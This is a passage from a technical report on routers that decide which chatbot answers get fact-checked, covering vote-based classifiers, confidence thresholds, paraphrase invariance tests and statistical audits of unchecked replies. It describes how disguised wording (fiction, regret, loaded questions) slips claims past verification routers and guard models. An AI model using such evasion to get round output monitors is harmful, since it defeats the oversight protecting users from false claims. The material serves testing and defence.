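2. The model separates the objective part from the subjective part, and then decides whether the objective part is verifiable.
3. The model argues that the sentence is verifiable and that it isn't, and then judges the two arguments twice, in opposite orders.

The first two answers count as one vote each, and the two judgements in the third count as half a vote each. A sentence with more than 1.5 of the 3 votes is labelled a factual claim. The table shows how often GPT-4's final label was correct on 816 sentences from political speeches.

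| | Share of sentences | GPT-4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes agree | 48.8% | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| Votes differ | 51.2% | 74.6% | 90.8% |

GPT-4 made only about six errors on the sentences where the votes agreed. If a router skipped verification only when every vote was "no claim", it would miss at most about six of the 521 factual claims, or 1.2%. It would send the verifier all the undisputed claims and every disputed sentence, and the disputed sentences alone are over half of the total.

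The variety of the prompts seems to matter more than the number of answers. When Ni and colleagues asked GPT-4 the direct question 11 times, with reasoning, the answers agreed on 58% of the sentences, but the agreed answer was right only 84.2% of the time. However, the second and third prompts use about 6.5 and 8.5 times as many tokens as the first, so the whole procedure uses about 16 times as many tokens as asking once.

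Agreement was a less reliable sign of accuracy with a weaker model. GPT-3.5 was right on 90.4% of the sentences where its votes agreed, and about 97% of its errors on those sentences were missed claims. In a router built on that model, the votes would often agree and still miss a claim, and nobody would notice. The test sentences were also ordinary political speech, not claims disguised to evade detection. All three prompts go to one model, so a disguise that exploits a weakness in that model could make all three votes wrong.

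### Amazon's agreement threshold

In Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, several models independently translate each conversation, and confidence is the share of models whose translations mean the same thing. The developer sets a minimum share, called the confidence threshold.

For example, an employee might ask about parental leave after "2 years" at the company, when the policy requires more than 12 months. If the description of the length-of-service variable doesn't mention units, one model might record 24 and another 2, leading to opposite verdicts. When too few models agree, the service returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, with up to two competing interpretations and examples of how they differ. The chatbot can then ask the employee what they meant.

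According to AWS, a higher threshold, such as 0.9, makes definite results more accurate but returns more inputs as ambiguous. A lower one, such as 0.5, accepts more translations, including more wrong ones. AWS advises developers who see too many ambiguous results to improve their descriptions before lowering the threshold. Some changes to the threshold have no effect because confidence can take only certain values. If three models translated each input, the confidence could only be about 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 would give the same results.

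An "ambiguous" result is harder to overlook than Amazon's warning about untranslated claims, because AWS ranks it as the worst of the five findings that determine the overall result. If one claim is ambiguous and the rest are valid, the overall result is "ambiguous". But the threshold detects only disagreement between the models, so if they all leave out the same word, the confidence is still 1.

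### What to do when the router is unsure

Sentinel's sample code lets a prompt through when the classifier is uncertain, whereas a default-to-check policy lets an item through only when the router is confident that it needs no check.

How confident it should be depends on the harm each error does. If a missed claim does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, including the cost of the check, the system should check an item when the probability that it needs a check is above

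*F* / (*F* + *M*)

By this formula, the sample code's threshold of 0.6 makes sense only if a false alarm is 1.5 times as harmful as a missed claim. Few developers would accept that ratio for medical questions. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.05. The formula assumes that the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, so a developer has to test the scores before relying on such a low threshold.

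The system should also check the answer by default when the router has no proper basis for a decision, such as when the classifier times out, receives only part of a long prompt or receives text in a language absent from its training data.

llm-semantic-router recommends cautious thresholds and fallbacks for finance, healthcare and law, so that more traffic goes to fact-checking. *vLLM Semantic Router* illustrates domain-specific thresholds with a safety classifier that flags a suspected attack at a confidence of 0.4 in financial conversations and 0.65 elsewhere. A similar rule could send every request on a medical topic to fact-checking, whatever Sentinel's label.

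Such a rule depends on recognising the topic. The topic classifier may label a bedtime story in which a grandmother treats a fever as fiction, so that the looser threshold applies. If the strict threshold misses 2% of claims, the loose one misses 8%, and the classifier recognises nine in ten medical requests, the overall miss rate on medical claims is 2.6%. A company that runs only a medical chatbot can avoid the problem by applying the strict threshold to everything.

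Some routers have an explicit "unsure" label, which is useful only if it leads to a check or a question. Claimify drops any sentence it labels "Cannot be disambiguated" without checking it or asking about it. A safer system would send the verifier each plausible reading of the sentence and report a problem if any reading turned out to be false.

When no check is possible, the system can still mark the reply as unverified. HaluGate's mark depends on Sentinel's label, but marking every unchecked reply would also cover the ones Sentinel mislabels. The words "not checked" are accurate for a poem as well as a birth date. But if half of all replies carried a visible mark, users would probably stop noticing it. One compromise is to record the status of every reply for other software and show it to users only when the router was unsure or the topic is sensitive.

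### Checking everything

The simplest way to stop people evading a router is to remove it. This is often practical when the evidence is already available. The 76 to 162 ms that vLLM reports for HaluGate's full check adds only 0.3 to 3% to the language model's generation time, and slightly less without Sentinel.

Newer detectors are even faster. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one that processes texts in batches and takes about 2 ms for each short text, 11 ms for 8,000 tokens and 63 ms for 24,000. Sentinel takes about 12 ms to decide whether to check. The hardware may differ, but a router saves no time if it takes as long as the check it avoids.

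A system can also check claims while the model is still writing. *LettucePrevent* (2026) adds a detector to the step where the model chooses its next token. A simple detector for numbers reduced unsupported numbers by more than 60% in every model tested, with little delay. Because such a detector ignores framing, it could catch "1950" in a fond memory as easily as in a plain statement, but it might also interfere with invented numbers in a story.

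A system that checks everything can still miss errors. On long documents, the detector in *Fast and Faithful* found only 55% of the unsupported text, compared with 6% for a detector that could read just part of each document. Training methods that made the *Fast and Faithful* detector more sensitive also produced too many false alarms, which its developers considered harmful to users.

The main argument for keeping a router even when checks take little compute is that unnecessary checks could spoil creative replies with pointless warnings or, worse, block them. This problem is largely confined to creative requests that come with evidence, such as a story based on a travel guide. Most requests for poems involve no database results or documents, so HaluGate would have nothing to compare the poem with.

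Even in a creative reply, the system can run the check without showing every result. It could ignore statements that the evidence doesn't mention, such as a line about whispering leaves, and silently correct only those that the evidence contradicts, such as the grandfather's date. A novel that deliberately changes history would still cause false alarms, so the user needs a way to turn the corrections off.

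Huang and colleagues measured a cost of 17.86 cents for search-based checking of a news article full of claims. At that rate, checking 10,000 similar texts would cost $1,786, and a router that skipped half of them would save $893. A language model that judges answers without searching is cheaper. vLLM estimates 1 to 3 cents per request, or $100 to $300 for 10,000, but with a delay of 2 to 5 seconds. Those figures are for GPT-4, an old model, and current prices are probably lower.

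A system with both kinds of check could compare every answer with the evidence the agent has already collected, which takes less compute, and use a router only to decide which claims justify a search. A claim that evaded this router would still be checked against that evidence. If the agent had looked up the Eiffel Tower, the system would check the 1950 date however it was worded. Without such a lookup, the system would check the date only if the router selected it for a search.

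## Testing, monitoring and auditing unchecked claims

Any system that keeps a router lets some claims through unchecked, and its developer needs to know how many, but ordinary logs don't record this. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the verifier examined 4,950, so a developer can find the 350 false alarms among them. The other 5,050 have no verdict, and in the log the 400 missed claims look the same as requests with nothing to verify, such as requests for poems. A miss rate calculated only from requests with a verdict would be zero, no matter how many claims the router missed.

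### Partial verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. It arises when doctors give a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients whose screening result was abnormal. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an imaginary cancer screening programme.

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
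|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. Five of those 40 had cancer, so if the same rate holds for all 400 people with normal scans, that group contains 50 cancers. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives 67 cancers. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

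This correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that within each group, the people who had a biopsy resemble those who didn't. A developer can meet that condition by sending a random sample of pass-throughs to an auditor. User complaints don't meet it, because people complain about errors they notice, and they can easily overlook a false date in a fond memory.

The correction is also unreliable when the sample contains few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, the corrected detection rate would be 77%; with one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a detection rate of 100% after correction. One missed case would have reduced that to 70%. A developer who audits 40 pass-throughs and finds nothing wrong has equally weak evidence.

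### Rewording one claim many ways

Before release, when there is no traffic to audit, a developer can test whether wording alone changes the router's decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced this method, the invariance test, for language software. The tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the result and checks whether the result stays the same. The inputs don't need labels, because the test only compares outputs.

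For a verification router, the procedure could be:

1. Collect plain claims, or requests for facts, on the subjects the product covers.
2. Reword each one with typos, synonyms, a different word order, a full paraphrase and some irrelevant context. Then add the framings that routers tend to misread, such as regret, fiction and loaded questions.
3. Have a person confirm that each version still conveys the same claim.
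4. Run every version through the router and record its label and score.
5. Count the claims for which the router passes at least one version through.
6. Repeat the test with control sentences that have the same framing but contain no fact.

The ordinary rewordings in step 2 follow a five-level scheme from *When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026). Step 3 can use the questions that annotators answered in *When Claims Evolve* (2025): whether the original fact-check still applied to the reworded claim, whether the main claim was the same, and whether a typical social media user might write the reworded version.

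The controls in step 6 matter because a router that never checked anything would pass an invariance test. Huot and colleagues point out that a router that always makes the same choice is perfectly consistent. The controls require the router to send "It's a shame that Paris only finished the Eiffel Tower in 1950" to the verifier, but not "It's a shame that the Eiffel Tower is so ugly".

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) uses a strict measure called the label flip rate, which is the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the label. A router could pass if every version of every claim reached the verifier and no more than, say, 10% of the controls did.

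Each extra rewording is another chance to change the label, so developers who compare the flip rates of two versions of a router should use the same rewordings for both.

Testers should also compare results claim by claim. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that language models' average accuracy stayed fairly stable under paraphrase while many individual answers changed. Similarly, a router could catch 92 of 100 plain claims and 92 of their 100 rewordings but miss different claims in each set. Up to 16 of the 100 claims would then have a version that goes unchecked.

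### What published rewording tests have found

Nobody seems to have published such a test of a fact-checking router, but there are several published tests of similar software. Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models, which judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe. Of the replies that a model confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe. Of those it confidently rated unsafe, 36 to 75% had a paraphrase that it rated safe. A change from "unsafe" to "safe" is equivalent to a router missing a claim. However, some of these percentages are round numbers, which suggests that the unsafe group was small.

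*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared routers that choose which language model answers a request. Lu and colleagues altered requests with paraphrases, grammatical changes, synonyms and typos, and measured how often each router still chose the same model. The vLLM Semantic Router came last of the 11 routers they ranked on this measure. They attribute such results partly to the routers' use of BERT, which is known to be sensitive to surface changes.

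The test used the router's topic classifier, not Sentinel, and a choice among many models can change more easily than a yes-or-no label. But the topic classifier was based on ModernBERT, as Sentinel originally was, so the result is a good reason to run the same test on Sentinel.

In the study by Huot and colleagues, a language model that assigned requests to 11 other models kept the same choice for only about 60% of reworded requests. Typos changed its choice about as often as full paraphrases did. Simpler routers, which copied the best choice for the most similar past requests, did well at assigning the original requests among a group of specialised models. Their accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers reworded the requests.

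*MTTM* (2023) tested commercial software that filters abusive messages, advertising and pornography. Its reworded messages caused errors in up to 84% of cases for Google's software, up to 83% for Huawei's and up to 51% for Baidu's. The products have probably changed since.

### What 27 correct answers can prove

Sentinel's model card reports 100% accuracy on 27 borderline prompts that its developers selected. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If Sentinel got one such prompt in ten wrong, it would still have a 0.9²⁷ ≈ 6% chance of a perfect score. The highest error rate consistent with no errors in *n* tests, at 95% confidence, is

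1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If all 27 test answers are correct, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 10.5%. A common shortcut, 3/*n*, gives 11%. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a developer would need 299 correct answers in a row.

The bound on the miss rate is even looser, because only prompts that need a check can reveal a miss. If 14 of the 27 prompts needed one, the miss rate among prompts that need a check could be as high as 19%. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of borderline prompts, but llm-semantic-router describes the set as curated, and developers may well choose examples they already thought about during training.

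Rewording claims doesn't solve the problem of sample size. Ten versions of 30 claims make 300 sentences, but a router that has trouble with one claim will probably fail on several versions of it, so *n* in the formula should be closer to 30 than to 300.

### Auditing a random sample

Once the system is running, the most direct way to estimate misses is to audit a random sample of pass-throughs. In the 10,000-request example, an auditor who examined 300 of the 5,050 pass-throughs would find about 24 that needed a check, a false-omission rate of 8% (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 11%).

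To convert this into a miss rate, the developer estimates the number of missed claims, 0.08 × 5,050 = 404. The router correctly sent 4,600 requests to verification, so the miss rate is 404 / (404 + 4,600), or 8.1%, again with an interval of about 5 to 11%. This calculation treats the 4,600 as exact, but in practice the developer would also have to audit a sample of the requests sent to verification, since a verifier judges claims and doesn't necessarily record whether a request needed checking.

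The two rates can be far apart on other traffic. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a simple keyword filter and tested it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, and only 4.1% of the comments it let through were toxic, but it missed 67% of the toxic comments.

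When few requests need a check, a miss rate estimated from a small sample is also much less certain. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 requests need a check, and the router has the same error rates as before. It then misses 80 claims, which are among the 8,450 requests it passes through. An audit of 385 pass-throughs would find about four of the 80, which is consistent with a miss rate from 3 to 20%.

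Lawyers face this problem when they search large document collections for evidence. They call the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes how some became fixated on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that the resulting estimate of how many relevant documents the search found is several times less precise than that margin implies. Developers should calculate a confidence interval for the miss rate itself, and choose the method carefully, because Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found that one common approximation often gives intervals that are too narrow.

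### Published audits of what filters let through

No published audit seems to cover the claims that a fact-checking router lets through unchecked. The closest examples come from content moderation. Wei and colleagues labelled about 400 comments still visible on each of six Reddit forums in December 2022. They estimated that 7% of the remaining comments on r/politics contained personal attacks and that moderation had removed at most 10% of all attacks. On r/legaladvice, the figures were 1.5% and at most 84%. The removal figures are upper limits because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was an attack. They include removals by both human moderators and software.

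*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used classifiers to select Reddit comments for human review, then checked 400 that the classifiers had not selected. About 1.25% of those broke a common rule, compared with about one in five of the selected comments. The paper treats 1.25% as a low error rate, but whether it is low depends on the size of the unselected group. If unselected comments outnumbered selected ones by 20 to 1, they would contain about 25 violations for every 20 that reviewers found. The study accounts for these misses in its margins of error.

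### When evasion is rare

Random audits work well for errors that occur in 8% of pass-throughs, but deliberate evasion is probably much rarer. If one pass-through in 1,000 is an evasive claim, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Aim | Random audits needed |
|---|---|
| Find at least one evasive claim, with 63% probability | 1,000 |
| Find at least one, with 95% probability | About 3,000 |
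| Estimate how common they are, to within a fifth | About 96,000 |

The last figure comes from Wei and colleagues. All three figures assume that the auditor recognises every evasive claim. If the auditor misses one in five, it takes about 3,750 audits to have a 95% chance of finding one. One example may not reveal a pattern either, since an auditor who finds a single false date in a fond memory cannot tell whether the user meant to evade the check.

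Auditing the riskiest pass-throughs more often can reduce the number of audits needed to find an evasive claim. Suppose 1 in 1,000 pass-throughs is evasive, and a risk score places half of the evasive ones in its top 5%. Then 1 in 100 pass-throughs in that group is evasive, and 300 audits there have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Risk-weighted sampling

A risk-weighted sample contains a larger share of bad cases than the full set of pass-throughs, so the developer weights each audited item by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the example below, a risk score divides the 5,050 pass-throughs into two groups, and an auditor examines 150 from each.

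| Group | Pass-throughs | Audited | Misses found | Each counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 550 | 150 | 60 | 3.67 | 220 |
| Lower risk | 4,500 | 150 | 6 | 30 | 180 |
| Total | 5,050 | 300 | 66 | | 400 |

Weighting the results gives the correct false-omission rate, 400 of 5,050, or 7.9%. Without weighting, the rate would appear to be 22% (66 of 300).

This audit finds 66 misses instead of about 24, which helps a developer who wants examples to study. But it estimates the overall rate hardly any better than a simple random sample, because each miss in the lower-risk group counts as 30 misses in the estimate. Auditing 70 higher-risk and 230 lower-risk items would narrow the interval by about a sixth. Wei and colleagues recommend a small pilot audit to find the best split between the groups. They calculated that dividing Reddit comments by risk would reduce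 the labelling needed by 15 to 42%.

A poor risk score makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as every pass-through has some chance of selection. That condition is easy to break. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2019) gives the example of reviewers who start with the videos a classifier scores as most likely to be bad, and so may never reach the low-scoring ones. For a verification router, the low-scoring items include the best-disguised claims, so the router's score alone is a poor measure of risk. Better signs include dates and numbers in the answer, tool results that nobody compared with the answer, and a large audience.

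Thompson, Yang and Farooq (2026) describe a system that Pinterest uses to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. Every day, the system samples what users viewed, giving more weight to content with high exposure or high risk, and a language model labels the sample. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of a moderation system, also re-examines content that scored below the threshold, depending partly on how many views it has had. A fact-checking system could likewise re-examine a low-scoring answer that many people share.

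### Planted claims and sudden shifts

A developer can also plant test claims, plain and disguised, in the stream of requests. The developer knows which of these claims need a check, so any of those that the router lets through unchecked is a confirmed miss. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) describes a similar precaution for ClaimBuster's training data, where labellers also had to label screening sentences that tested the quality of their work.

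Planted claims are particularly good at revealing changes in the router's performance. If the router catches 90 of 100 disguised claims one week and 70 the next, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Planted claims can also test the auditors if some are included in the audit sample. But they cover only the disguises the developer has thought of. They should also be run through test accounts with separate memory, since an agent might otherwise store a planted date of 1950 and repeat it to a real user.

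Measuring the share of requests that the router passes through requires no labels, and llm-semantic-router suggests monitoring the balance of factual and non-factual traffic. A sudden change in the pass-through share may indicate a faulty update or a new way around the router. The share is too crude a measure to detect rare evasion, though. With 10,000 requests a day, it could easily vary by a percentage point by chance, while evasive requests add only 0.05 points if they make up one pass-through in 1,000.

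Breaking the figures down by topic, source and user makes smaller problems visible. If the share for medical questions rises from 10 to 20% over 1,000 requests, something has almost certainly changed. Shares by source can show that sentences from one website usually skip the check. A high share for one user is harder to interpret, because the user may write a lot of poetry. It is more telling when a user receives a warning, rewords the question several times and stops once an answer arrives without a warning.

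### Which decisions to log

vLLM suggests using HaluGate's headers, the machine-readable warnings it attaches to answers, for audit logs. But a request labelled as needing no check gets no warning, so a log built only from warnings would omit the very answers that an auditor needs to sample.

The vLLM Semantic Router version 0.1 guide recommends tracking misclassified requests and shows how to turn on detailed logging for the fact-check signal. Such a log can contain the classifier's decisions, but someone still has to judge whether they were right.

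Google's sentence-level flag and Amazon's NO_TRANSLATIONS finding are more useful here because they mark content that the service didn't check. When a result is valid, AWS advises developers to log the rules that prove the claims. Developers should also log any untranslated text, because otherwise the record won't show what the proof left out.

For each pass-through, an auditor would need:

- the request, the answer and any tool results
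- the router's label, score, threshold and software version
- the reason for skipping the check, such as a creative label, a timeout or a missing translation
- the item's chance of selection for audit
- the result of any later check

Without the chance of selection, nobody can reweight a risk-based sample afterwards.

### Who should do the audit

If a copy of the router did the audit, it would give everything that skipped fact-checking the same label again and find no missed claims. A different language model could find some, but models share many errors, so it may well miss the same disguised claims. The auditor should also read the answer, even if the router reads only the request. Otherwise, it will approve a bedtime story with a wrong date because the request was for fiction.

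A developer can partly correct for a model's mistakes by testing it on items that people have already labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real misses that the auditing model flags, and specificity is the share of correct pass-throughs that it accepts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the same correction to a model that identified similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and whose sensitivity was 87.1% and specificity 96.8%. If an auditing model with those rates flagged 30 of 300 pass-throughs, the corrected false-omission rate would be 8.1%, not the uncorrected 10%.

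The correction fails when misses are rare. Even with no misses, this model would wrongly flag 3.2% of items. If one pass-through in 1,000 were an evasive claim, the model would raise about 32 false alarms for each evasive claim, so a person would have to review whatever it flagged.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can also make the estimate less accurate if the test items differ from the real ones. Suppose the true false-omission rate is 8%, but the model recognises only 40% of the misses because most are disguised. It would flag about 6.1% of pass-throughs, and the correction, which still assumes that the model recognises 87.1% of misses, would reduce the estimate to 3.5%. The labelled test items should therefore include disguised claims.

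Even trained human annotators disagree about what counts as a claim. One solution is to have two people label each item independently and to report disputed cases separately. If they agreed that 16 of the 24 misses were claims and disagreed on the other eight, the false-omission rate would be between 5.3% and 8%. The auditors should also record whether each missed claim was false, because a router that mostly misses correct dates can do much less harm than another with the same miss rate.

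### Privacy and cost

To audit pass-throughs, someone must read conversations that no system has flagged, and people may share personal matters in small talk or fiction. Wei and colleagues treated even public Reddit comments as personal data under European law, and justified using them partly as scientific research. A company auditing private chats would need its own legal basis.

Removing names, limiting access and deleting samples after the audit all reduce the risk to users. Letting users opt out is fairer to them, but anyone who wants to evade the check can opt out too. The audit then no longer covers all pass-throughs, and reweighting can't correct for people who had no chance of being selected.

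If an audit takes three minutes per item, 300 items take 15 hours and 3,000 take 150. Measuring the rate of rare evasion with 96,000 random audits would take 4,800 hours, which few companies would pay for. Using language models as auditors costs less, but *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) found that a separate labelling job for every experiment was impractical on a platform running hundreds of experiments at once. A developer with a limited budget could combine a small random audit each week with a larger one after every change to the router.

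### Training on the misses

The misses an audit finds are useful training examples. After *MTTM* retrained a moderation model on its reworded messages, the model's error rate on such messages fell to between 0 and 5.9%, with no loss of accuracy on the original test. This shows that the model can learn to recognise kinds of rewording it has been trained on, but not that it will recognise new ones.

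Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give all paraphrases of a text the same score. Training towards the average score made the models more consistent but less accurate, because it pushed them towards calling everything safe. The same could happen with a router. If a plain claim scores 0.95 and four disguised versions score 0.20 each, the average is 0.35. With a threshold of 0.6 for checking, training towards that average would teach the router to let the plain claim through as well. When an auditor has confirmed that the claim needs a check, the developer can train on that label instead.

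Pinneri and Louizos used a more cautious target, which reduced label changes in all six models. But the improvement didn't carry over fully to unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. On those styles, the larger Granite Guardian model changed its label less often for replies it had confidently rated unsafe, but more often for those it had confidently rated safe (27%, up from 19%).

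A developer can use audit results for both training and measurement if it records how each item entered the sample. *Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which human labels improve a model while the weighted estimate remains unbiased. The developer should still keep some missed claims out of training to test the next version, and audit a fresh random sample after releasing it, since some of the people who disguised claims to evade the old version will have found new ways to do so.
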